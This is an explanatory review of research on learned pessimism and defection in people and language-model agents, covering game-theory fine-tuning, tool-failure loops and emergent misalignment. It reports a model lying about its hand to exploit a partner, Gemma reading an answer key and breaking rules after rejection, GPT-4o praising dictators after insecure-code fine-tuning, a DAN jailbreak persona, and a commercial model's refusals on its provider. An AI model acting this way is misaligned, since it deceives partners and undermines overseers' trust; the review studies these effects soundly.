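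In a trust game, the first player can keep 50 units of money or hand them to a second player. The money triples if handed over, and the second player decides how much of the 150 units to return. The first player profits from handing over the money only if more than 50 units come back, and a researcher can ask the first player how much they expect to get back.

### People who had learned to defect

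In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether people carry defection from one set of rules to another. They had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, changing partners after each game. Some played long games, where each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so games averaged eight rounds. Others played short games, where that chance was 1/8 and most games ended after one round.

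In both versions, two players earned 4 units each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the defector earned 5 in the long games or 6 in the short ones. Defecting on a cooperative partner in a short game therefore gained a player 2 units immediately and lost them less than half a unit, on average, from later cooperation. People mostly cooperated in the long games and mostly defected in the short ones. Peysakhovich and Rand adjusted the starting payments so that people from the short games did not end up poorer.

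Everyone then played several one-shot games, including the trust game. On average, people who had played short games expected the second player to return 33 units, while those who had played long games expected 48. This is direct evidence that experiencing defection can lower expectations in a different game, because the expectations were not inferred from people's choices.

However, the lower expectation was accurate. Second players returned about 33 of the 150 units (22.1 per cent) after short games and 51 (33.7 per cent) after long ones. Everyone in a session had played under the same rules, so people from the short games were facing others who were also less generous. The researchers would have needed to pair them with people from the long games to show that their pessimism was unwarranted. The experiment also didn't include people who had played neither type of game, so it can't show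 whether short games lowered expectations or long games raised them.

Changed expectations do not explain all of the results. In a dictator game, one player divides 100 units with a recipient who has no say, so the player doesn't need to predict what the recipient will do. People gave away 9.5 per cent after short games and 22.7 per cent after long ones. Peysakhovich and Rand repeated this test online with 237 Americans, using recipients who had not played any earlier game, and found a similar gap (16.5 against 27.4 per cent).

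Peysakhovich and Rand attribute the spillover mainly to habits and norms. As evidence, they report that it was weaker among people who did well on three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers, which test whether someone stops to think. The earlier games had no reliable effect on the 31 people who got all three right. In a second laboratory experiment, with 122 people, those who had played long games were also more willing to pay to punish selfish players. Peysakhovich and Rand acknowledge that beliefs about how generous other people are might also have played a part.

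Experience of defection does not always carry over to later games. In a later experiment, people played both short and long repeated games, and those who moved from short games to long ones cooperated at a high rate from the first long game. They may still have been pessimistic, because long games can make cooperation worth trying even for a pessimist. With Peysakhovich and Rand's long-game payoffs, suppose a partner either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Against a tit-for-tat partner, playing tit-for-tat earns 32 units on average and always defecting earns 12. Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns 7 and always defecting earns 8. Defecting is therefore the better choice only for a player so pessimistic that they put the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner below 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

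### Learners that settle on mutual defection

Artificial agents often learn to defect without meeting a partner designed to do so. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to 1996, when Sandholm and Crites found that small neural networks playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma tended to end up always defecting. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues found the same with methods that adjust action probabilities directly.

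This happens because each agent learns as though its partner were a fixed part of the environment. However likely the partner is to cooperate in a given round, defecting earns more in that round. In a repeated game, an agent could also learn that cooperating now brings cooperation later, but only if its partner reciprocates. If neither agent reciprocates at the start, neither can learn this. As each defects more often, the other's rewards fall, and both end up with 1 point a round instead of 3.

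Two agents can learn to defect against each other without either expecting the other to defect. The immediate gain from defecting is largest when the partner always cooperates. Simple reward learning can produce mutual defection in agents that store no forecast of what their partners will do, even though the final behaviour looks like the result of mutual distrust.

Piche and colleagues asked whether language models might avoid this outcome because they have learned human norms of cooperation from text. The researchers trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, by having each model play against itself. The training compared the rewards from several plays of the same game, much like the reward training in the previous section. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they called the two actions A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. All the models began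 with rewards above the level of mutual defection, but their rewards gradually fell to that level.

The same happened in two bargaining games. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then states how many coins they want. If their claims add up to more than ten, each gets a share in proportion to their claim. Both do best over time if they report their hands honestly and the player who values the coins more takes them all.

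The trained models reported their hands honestly but then claimed every coin. Under the splitting rule, a larger claim brings more coins in that round whatever the partner claims, so claiming every coin is no better evidence of pessimism than defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, which made them cooperate unconditionally, and paired them with the greedy models. A greedy model earned 50.6 a round from such a partner, slightly more than the 49.9 that two cooperators earned from each other, while its partner earned only 17.5. Because greed did not lower the greedy model's reward, the pairing could not show whether the model wrongly expected its partner to be greedy too.

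A model's learned behavior depended heavily on its partner. One new model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which was much larger and too trusting. The new model learned to exploit this partner, sometimes by wrongly stating that its own hand had won. Another new model, trained against a fixed partner that rewarded cooperation and punished greed, learned to cooperate. The comparison did not include a fixed partner that always defected, and the learners did not play a new game where their habits might have been a mistake.

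### Fine-tuning on the prisoner's dilemma and testing elsewhere

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment closest to the one needed. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small language model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with five kinds of partner. One played tit-for-tat, one chose at random, one always defected, one always cooperated and one was another language model learning at the same time. The prompt listed the payoffs and described the previous round, and the model answered "action1" or "action2".

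A model rewarded with its own points learned to defect almost every time against tit-for-tat, even though steady cooperation with that partner earns 3 points a round and steady defection soon earns only 1. This is probably because each answer was rewarded only with the points from that round. In any single round, defecting earned exactly one point more than cooperating (4 rather than 3 if the partner cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defected).

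In the prisoner's dilemma, a model gains one point by defecting whether its partner always cooperates (4 instead of 3) or always defects (1 instead of 0). Two models trained with these partners could therefore both learn to defect, despite opposite experiences of other players. Putting both in a stag hunt with cooperative partners would be a way to test whether their expectations differ. Tennant and colleagues show how models behaved while training with all five partners, but they report results on other games only for models trained with tit-for-tat or with another learning model.

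Those transfer tests covered five games, including a stag hunt, and used the new labels "action3" and "action4". Each model tended to behave similarly in all five, so models that had learned to defect kept much of that tendency. However, the partner in every test chose at random. In this version of the stag hunt, playing safe earns 3 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if it defects. Against a random partner, cooperating and playing safe both earn 2 points on average, so never cooperating did not lower a model's expected score. Testing for false pessimism would require a partner that cooperates well over half the time.

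Further checks suggest that some of what transferred was a habit tied to the layout of the prompt. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original two labels, the selfish model kept choosing "action2" and so appeared cooperative. When they reversed the order of both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, which put cooperation where defection had been, models trained on their own points cooperated as often as they had previously defected. Most other changes of order made little difference. The selfish pattern also appeared in prompts that mentioned a game and a partner's last move but gave no payoffs. An untrained model was a poor comparison because it often failed to give a valid answer.

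Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, trained models without partners. They fine-tuned 49 small language models separately on each of 15 games, using answers computed from game theory, and tested them on the other 14. They labelled the actions with random letters in random order, so a model could not succeed by favouring a label or a position. Training on the prisoner's dilemma improved play in two other games where the selfish action is always best, and training on those games improved play in the prisoner's dilemma. The models had learned to defect from the computed answers, without encountering a defecting partner, and they applied this to other games.

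Training did not transfer meaningfully between these games and Harmony, in which cooperating earns a higher score whatever the partner does. A blanket habit of defecting should have made play in Harmony worse, so this result is some evidence against such a habit. It is little evidence for or against pessimism, because even a player who expects defection should cooperate in Harmony.

The stag hunt in this study could not reveal pessimism either. The target answer was an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with a fixed probability. With payoffs R for joint cooperation, T for playing safe beside a cooperator, P when both play safe and S for cooperating alone, that probability is

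(P − S) / (R − S − T + P).

For the stag hunt at the start of this section, the value is 3/4, which is also the level of trust at which cooperating and playing safe earn the same. Under this scoring, always cooperating with a reliable partner would count as an error.

Other studies have also trained models to play strategically without exposing them to betrayal. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that ordinary language models cooperate too much in economic games and respond too little to incentives. They fine-tuned models on strategies computed for a self-interested player or for a moral one. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned players chose equilibrium strategies much more often than players that had not been fine-tuned. Some tests paired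 the two kinds of player, but a player that has learned the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma should defect against any partner.

### Methods that restore cooperation

Piche and colleagues kept language models from becoming greedy with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reward training adjusts an action's probability according to the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment also counts the partner's advantage, weighted by how well the agent itself has done so far:

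A(own, now) + βγ × A(partner, now) × [discounted sum of A(own, earlier)].

Here β sets the strength of the extra term and γ discounts over time. Suppose leaving the coins to the partner has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the partner, and βγ is 1. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +1, the total is −1 + 2 = +1, so training makes leaving the coins more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, so training makes it less likely. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well and to hold back when they haven't, which in practice resembles tit-for-tat.

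The table shows the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen2.5-7B models trained in three ways. "Greedy" models were trained on their own rewards, "cooperative" models on the sum of both players' rewards, and "aligned" models with Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
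| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Aligned with aligned | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Aligned with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The aligned models earned much more with each other than greedy models did, and lost little to greedy partners. They also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 2.96 points a round, but only 1.0 when Piche and colleagues removed the extra term. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy models. When the researchers tried the method on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed answers.

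These models started from an ordinary Qwen model, so the experiment shows that the method can prevent greed, but not that it can reverse greed a model has already learned. Tennant and colleagues tested reversal by rewarding a model for its own points for 500 updates, then switching to one of two moral rewards for another 500. One was a 3-point penalty for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and the other was the sum of both players' points. The model became more cooperative, and in later tests it behaved much like models trained only on the moral rewards.

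This shows that further training can weaken a learned habit of defecting, but not that the model had expected defection or stopped expecting it, because the researchers changed what earned a reward instead of providing evidence about partners. The models trained on the joint payoff cooperated almost regardless of what their partner had done, even in a game where mutual defection earned 4 points each and mutual cooperation only 1. They seem to have replaced a habit of defecting with a habit of cooperating.

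How much the effects of such training carry over to other settings may depend on the game. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated environments. This happened after training on public goods games, in which several players contribute to a shared pot, but not after training on two-player reciprocity games. If a tendency to defect carries over in the same way, experiments with a single partner may underestimate how much training with a group of defectors changes an agent's behaviour elsewhere.

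### Measuring beliefs about partners separately

None of these training studies isolates defecting partners as the cause of later pessimistic expectations. Piche and colleagues measured rewards and behaviour, Tennant and colleagues measured choices and the moral rewards those choices would have earned, and Caiata and colleagues measured how closely choices matched an equilibrium. Only the human experiment also included questions about what people expected from others. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) describe "learned pessimism" in language models, but it came from lessons placed in a prompt, and they leave fine-tuning to future work.

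Researchers can already measure such beliefs in language models. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against partners with fixed strategies. After each sentence of its written reasoning, the researchers measured the probability it gave to each type of partner and the model's probability of defecting. In one game, the probability of defecting rose sharply after the model became confident that its partner always cooperated. The model defected because it expected cooperation, so its defection was not a sign of pessimism.

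To separate an expectation about partners from a habit, a researcher could train two identical copies of a model so that each copy's habit is the opposite of the behavior it learns to expect from partners. The first copy plays a Harmony game with partners that always defect. Joint cooperation earns 4, lone defection 3, lone cooperation 2 and joint defection 1, so the copy does best to cooperate and acquires a habit of cooperating. The second copy plays single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with partners that always cooperate, and it acquires a habit of defecting.

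Both copies and an unexposed copy then play the stag hunt with partners that always cooperate. The first copy should cooperate and the second should play safe if habits carry over, and they should do the reverse if expectations carry over.

Both copies must also receive the same amount of reward, or the first might only have learned to expect low rewards from games. The first earns 2 a round by cooperating with defectors, while the second earns 5 by defecting on cooperators. Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma gives both copies 2 a round without changing the best choice. A harder problem is that neither training game requires the copies to predict their partner's choice, so reward alone might not teach them to do it. The researcher could have both copies predict each partner's move before playing and reward them for accuracy, then ask for the same prediction in the stag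 hunt before they have seen any choices there.

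## Finished language models faced with failure or betrayal in the prompt

Researchers can give a language model a bad experience without training it, by putting a record of failures or betrayals in its prompt. The weights stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the context. In some of these experiments models seem to give up, while in others they keep trying something that has just failed.

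### Repeating a call that has just failed

To use a tool, an agent writes a call, such as a request to look up a contact, and a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the prompt. If the call fails, the prompt contains both the failed call and an error message. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether this record makes small models less likely to repeat the call.

Let C be the prompt before the attempt, C′ the prompt with the failed call and its error message added, and π the probability that the model writes call a. The "corrective gain" is

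G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C′).

A positive G means the record discourages the failed call. G was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office with twelve tools, it averaged −17.4, equivalent to roughly a 2.8-fold rise in the odds of each word fragment in the call. When the choice was limited to four candidate calls, the models gave the failing one a probability of 6 per cent before the attempt and 54 per cent after it failed.

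To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. Most of the effect remained, and Gumaan attributes 83 per cent of it to the presence of the call in the text, which the models tended to copy. The error messages had little influence. In a second set of tests, on repairing faulty programs, the messages slightly discouraged repetition, but the tendency to copy was stronger.

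Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks and varied what happened after a failure:

| After a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shows the call and error message | 31 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Prompt describes the failure without quoting the call | 16 per cent | 33 per cent |
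| Prompt shows the call, but the program blocks exact repeats | 8 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Program deletes the failed attempt | 80 per cent | 33 per cent |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition because it restored the prompt that had produced the mistake. The model always chose the most probable next word fragment, so the same prompt led to the same call. Some randomness in its choices would have made this less likely. Blocking repeats clearly reduced them but did not help the model solve more tasks.

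This is the opposite of giving up, but it isn't evidence of optimism, because a model can copy an action without expecting it to succeed. Copying could also make an agent passive. If the prompt shows that the agent has waited ten times, copying would favour waiting again, whatever the agent expects. Gumaan did not test this, and within each model family the larger model copied less, so the effect may be much weaker in large agents.

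### Looking for another way

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested what larger models do when a tool stops working. Their agents answered 830 questions by searching a library of 4,450 functions, and each question had at least two solutions. The researchers disabled the first function an agent tried and told the agent to use a different one. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly when all the functions worked and 41 per cent when it had to find a second solution. GPT-4o's score fell from 61 to 38 per cent. Much stronger agents have since replaced these models, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

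Poor searching probably explains these scores, although agents that expected every function to fail might have scored the same. In more than half of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to each question, disabling one hardly affected its accuracy, although a general expectation of failure should have lowered it there too. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer also took more turns than successful ones, whereas giving up early would have made them shorter.

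In another 12 to 26 per cent of the failures, depending on the model, the agent found a suitable function but never used it. The agent might have been too cautious about a new tool, or it might not have recognised that the function was useful. Comparing how often agents left suitable functions unused with and without an earlier breakdown would help to distinguish these explanations.

Wang and colleagues also gave agents only functions that could not answer the question, so giving up was correct. Llama 3.3 often stopped before it ran out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept going. Models can therefore differ in how readily they quit when they face the same failures, and a researcher has to measure this before attributing quitting to a bad history.

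### Replies that sound like giving up

Some models respond to repeated rejection with what reads like despair. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks, including impossible number puzzles, and rejected their answers over several turns. Another language model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the last. One of its replies included "I give up and cannot find the right arrangement". More than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations contained strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1 per cent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

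Giving up on an impossible puzzle is reasonable. The scale also measured emotional language, which may not match what a model expects or does. For example, a model could express despair while it keeps working, or quit in calm language.

To find where the tendency came from, Soligo and colleagues had each model continue the same partly written replies before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. When a reply began neutrally, Gemma introduced strong frustration in 2 per cent of continuations before this training and 6 per cent after it. The trained Qwen and OLMo models never introduced it. A short round of further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated responses from 35 to 0.3 per cent.

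Training changed Gemma's tendency to react to rejection with frustration, so that tendency is a lasting state, while the frustration in any one conversation builds up in context. The experiments do not show which part of Gemma's training strengthened the tendency, so they provide no evidence that uncontrollable failure did.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that simply rejecting Gemma's answers made it more likely to break rules, and that it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often. It may have come to expect honest attempts to fail, which was reasonable given that every answer on the task had been rejected.

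Jhaveri and colleagues propose attributing such a state to a model only if, among other things, the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A generalized expectation has to meet the same requirement. They also point out that safety tests usually start with a fresh model and so miss any behaviour that appears only after a history of failure. They recommend adding histories of both success and failure to the tests.

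### Longer memories of defection

When language models play repeated games, the prompt usually lists past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rounds listed from 0 to 80. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round had a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. The experiment covered seven models and four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and a "traveler's dilemma". In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and the player who claims less earns a bonus at the other's expense.

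The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in six of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 8.0 |
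| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. The declines ranged from small ones, such as Mistral's 3 points in the trust game, to a near-total loss of cooperation. The same model could almost stop cooperating in one game and cooperate steadily in another, so a long history does not create distrust in every game.

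Their explanation is that one defection provokes another, and a long list of past rounds keeps both visible. An agent that sees only the last two rounds soon stops seeing an old defection, while one that sees 80 keeps reading about it. Both players see the same list, so each has good reason to expect the other to defect, and once cooperation has collapsed, that expectation is mostly correct.

To measure distrust, the researchers counted two kinds of words in the models' written reasoning: defensive words such as "risk", "betray" and "suspicious", and cooperative words such as "trust", "mutual" and "together". In GPT-OSS-20B, cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand as the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds. Defensive words fell slightly too, from 14.4 to 12.9, but their share of the counted words rose because cooperative words fell more.

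These word counts are a rough guide to expectations. "Defect" is on the defensive list, so an agent that plans to exploit a trusting partner would score as more distrustful. "Trust" counts as cooperative even in a sentence warning against trusting a partner. The results fit a loss of interest in cooperation better than a growing fear of betrayal, but neither list measures how likely the model thinks its partner is to cooperate.

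### What restored cooperation

Liu and colleagues showed that the content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game, they kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 9.5 to 84.0 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B, but reached only 36.3 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. When the history contained 40 real rounds, Gemma's cooperation fell back to 10.6 per cent.

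The invented rounds may have raised the models' expectations of their partners. They also filled the prompt with the symbol for cooperation, which a model prone to copying would tend to repeat. Liu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of defections may push a model towards defecting. Gumaan's results make copying a serious possibility for small models, and the replacement experiment does not rule it out for larger ones.

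Shorter memories also increased cooperation. When two copies of Llama-4-Scout played the trust game, the one that saw two rounds of history cooperated on 32 per cent of rounds, while the one that saw 80 cooperated on 4 per cent. Both were still more likely to defect than to cooperate, so the second agent's caution was not clearly mistaken.

Telling the models to answer without written reasoning often raised cooperation, sometimes by a large amount. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game without reasoning and in 6.9 per cent of rounds with it. But Liu and colleagues highlight the game with the largest difference for each model, and the effect sometimes went the other way. In the trust game, Gemma cooperated 9.5 per cent of the time with reasoning and almost never without it. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term benefits also raised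 cooperation, including in games it had not been trained on, although 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice.

### Estimating the partner from the record

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* measured a model's beliefs about its partner separately from its choices. The model saw only the last ten rounds of each game. As rounds of mutual defection built up against a partner playing tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook this partner for one that always defects, and became more likely to defect itself. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds against this partner where the model's final guess was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

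This is closer to a false pessimistic expectation than a low cooperation rate is, because the partner would have cooperated again if the model had. But after ten rounds of mutual defection, such a partner looks exactly like one that always defects. The best evidence against constant defection was the partner's cooperative first move, which is no longer in a ten-round list by round 12. A longer memory would have helped here, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite in many of their games.

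The model could also have tested its partner by cooperating twice in a row. With the earlier payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator), the model would lose 2 points if its partner always defects. A tit-for-tat partner would cooperate again from the second round, so with T rounds left the model would gain 2T − 3 points by cooperating throughout. With 20 rounds left, the gain is 37 points, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above about 5 per cent.

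A language model can defect even when its partner never has. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) had Mixtral 8x7B play 250 games against partners that defected at random, each with its own fixed probability. The model generally defected more often against partners that defected more, though its defection rate levelled off against the most hostile ones. But against partners that never defected, its defection rate ranged from almost zero in some games to more than 60 per cent in others. Frequent defection in a single game is therefore weak evidence that betrayal caused it.

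Chojnacki also altered the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma-2B, after it had read each of the 64 possible three-round histories. Adding a pattern associated with the idea of sacrifice gave an average defection probability of 22 per cent, and subtracting it gave 69 per cent. Because the histories were the same, the model's choice depended on more than the partner's record. Patterns associated with the names of the two actions also had large effects, so such an intervention can change a choice without necessarily changing what the model expects from its partner.

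### A refusal policy described as helplessness

In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) studied one 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. The model readily analysed other companies and the market for recruitment software. When Lee asked it to judge its own provider or the provider's policies, it repeatedly said that it could not, often saying it had no access to internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", compares it to learned helplessness, and suggests that training had made the model withhold answers it was able to give.

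A refusal policy is enough to explain what Lee observed. A model rewarded for declining to judge its developer's conduct will learn to decline on that subject and work normally on others. It doesn't need to expect failure, and it controls its rewards, because declining earns them. The refusals also stayed within a few related subjects, whereas helplessness should have spread to others.

Lee makes no claim about the cause and acknowledges that the refusals may have legitimate reasons, such as safety or legal liability. The paper's formal model cannot settle the matter either. It gives the tendency to refuse as

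1 / (1 + exp[−β(A − C)]),

where A is "alignment pressure", C is competence and β sets how sharply refusals respond to the difference. Lee infers A and C from the conversation itself, so suitable values can be found for almost any pattern of refusals.

Under pressure, the model agreed that its refusals looked inconsistent, but Lee had suggested this to it, so its agreement is weak evidence about why it refused. Asking the same questions at the start of new conversations would have been more informative. If the model still refused, the long conversation could not have been the cause. If it answered, the earlier exchanges might have contributed to the refusals, possibly just by giving the model refusals to copy.

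### Removing the history and keeping notes

Deleting the history completely removes an in-context state, but the model that remains is not necessarily optimistic. In Liu and colleagues' trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated on only 3.4 per cent of rounds when it saw no history. Neither player could then reward the other for cooperating, so defection made sense even without a memory of betrayal. In Gumaan's experiment, deleting the record of a failure also deleted the information that could have prevented the next one.

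Many agents keep notes to retain such information. Wang and colleagues leave this kind of lasting memory to future work. None of the experiments in this section followed an agent's own notes across sessions, but notes could plausibly preserve pessimism.

Suppose a booking service is down for an hour and an agent's five calls to it all fail. The agent could write in its notes file, "The booking service was down on Tuesday afternoon; five calls failed," or it could write, "Booking tools don't work; ask the user to book." The second note leaves out the date and the number of attempts, and extends the failure to every booking tool. An agent that reads it the following week may never try one, and so never find evidence that the note is wrong. The model's weights have not changed, and a fresh copy given the same file would be just as cautious.

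Rewriting notes can make the pessimism stronger without any new failures. Suppose the agent starts as though it had seen one success and one failure. After five failed calls, it puts the chance of success at 1 in 7. If later summaries repeat the old failures without dates, and the agent counts them as new each time, its estimate falls to 1 in 17 after two more sessions, even though it has made no further calls.

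An agent designer can reduce the risk by having the agent record in its notes what failed, when and how often, and retry after a while. If the agent's caution disappears when a researcher deletes the notes, it was an in-context state, even if it had lasted many sessions.

### Caution towards something new

Five failures should make an agent more cautious about the tool that failed than about a different one. In the booking example, the agent put the chance that the same tool would work at 1 in 7, or 14 per cent. All five failures involved one tool, so they count as one bad example of tools in general. If the agent again starts from one good example and one bad one, it should put the chance that a new tool works at 1 in 3. If each call carries a penalty of 0.2 and a success brings a reward of 1, the agent should avoid the old tool and try the new one. An agent that avoids both has generalized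 too far, unless it has reason to think the tools share a cause of failure, such as the same server.

The same distinction applies to partners. The agents in Liu and colleagues' study played the same opponents throughout, so they were cautious toward the players who had defected. To test for unwarranted caution, a researcher could have an agent read 80 rounds of defection by one partner and then play a stag hunt with a new partner that always cooperates. For comparison, other copies of the model would read an equally long record of cooperation or no record.

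The researcher should also reverse the labels to guard against copying, so that the symbol for defection in the old record means cooperation in the new game. An agent that just repeats the most common symbol will then cooperate. If the agent instead plays safe and predicts before the first round that the new partner will probably defect, it has applied its expectation about the old partner to the new one.

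## Pessimism copied from text, and the tests that would detect it

Unlike a rat given inescapable shocks, a language model is trained on clinical textbooks, questionnaires, novels and first-person accounts of defeat and betrayal. It can therefore produce the words and choices of somebody who has given up, even if it has learned nothing from its own failures. It may be imitating this text, or its pessimism may belong to a character that it learned from text and that later training made more prominent.

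### Forecasting the GPT-4 anxiety result

Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the problem of imitation with a 2025 study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 the twenty items of a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Given only the questionnaire, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After reading an account of a traumatic event, such as a car accident or military ambush, it scored in the high range. A written relaxation exercise brought the score partway back down, and Ben-Zion and colleagues concluded that it had worked.

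Schulz and Scheuber tested whether somebody who had never seen GPT-4's answers could have predicted them from the texts. They gave other language models, trained on much the same literature, the texts and a description of the questionnaire. Each model estimated how a person who had read the texts would score. Three models from developers other than OpenAI, which makes GPT-4, correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. All three answered that they did not know the study, though it might still have been in their training data.

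A correct forecast shows that the experiment could not distinguish an anxiety-like state in GPT-4 from a continuation of the story. It doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked such a state, because a model with one would give the same answers. The forecasts also did not reproduce the score for each separate text. Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four other models and found that the relaxation texts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than any forecaster had predicted. They treat this as a reason to examine that model's internals, but not yet as evidence of a state, because a forecaster can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the tested model's state.

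The same test would also work for many experiments that put failures in a prompt. If other models can predict from a list of rejected answers that the next reply will sound defeated, the reply is weak evidence that the model is doing more than continuing a familiar kind of story.

### Being told and finding out

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states by how they enter a model. A state comes from description when the input names or shows it, as in a trauma story, an instruction to act depressed, or training examples in which somebody gives up. It comes from consequences when it follows from the results of the model's own actions, such as rewards that never come, and nothing in the input describes it. A researcher can also create a state directly by altering the model's weights or internal activity.

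An experiment by Olsson and Phelps shows why the difference matters even when the behaviour looks the same. Some people received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive it, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups showed the same bodily fear response when they could see the face. When the face appeared too briefly for them to notice it, the first two groups still responded, but the third did not.

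### Narrow training, broad change

Training examples can affect a model's behaviour far beyond their subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions, an effect they named "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that they found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code itself did not cause the change.

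Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and also with rewards alone, using a grader that favoured wrong answers. A reward is a single number and can't describe a character, yet these models mentioned alternative characters in their written reasoning more often than before. One was DAN, a character that people ask chatbots to play to get them to drop their safety rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewards drew on something already present in the model. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was linked to toxic characters. Adding the pattern made an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

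Later work supports this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small group of activity patterns that a model had before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

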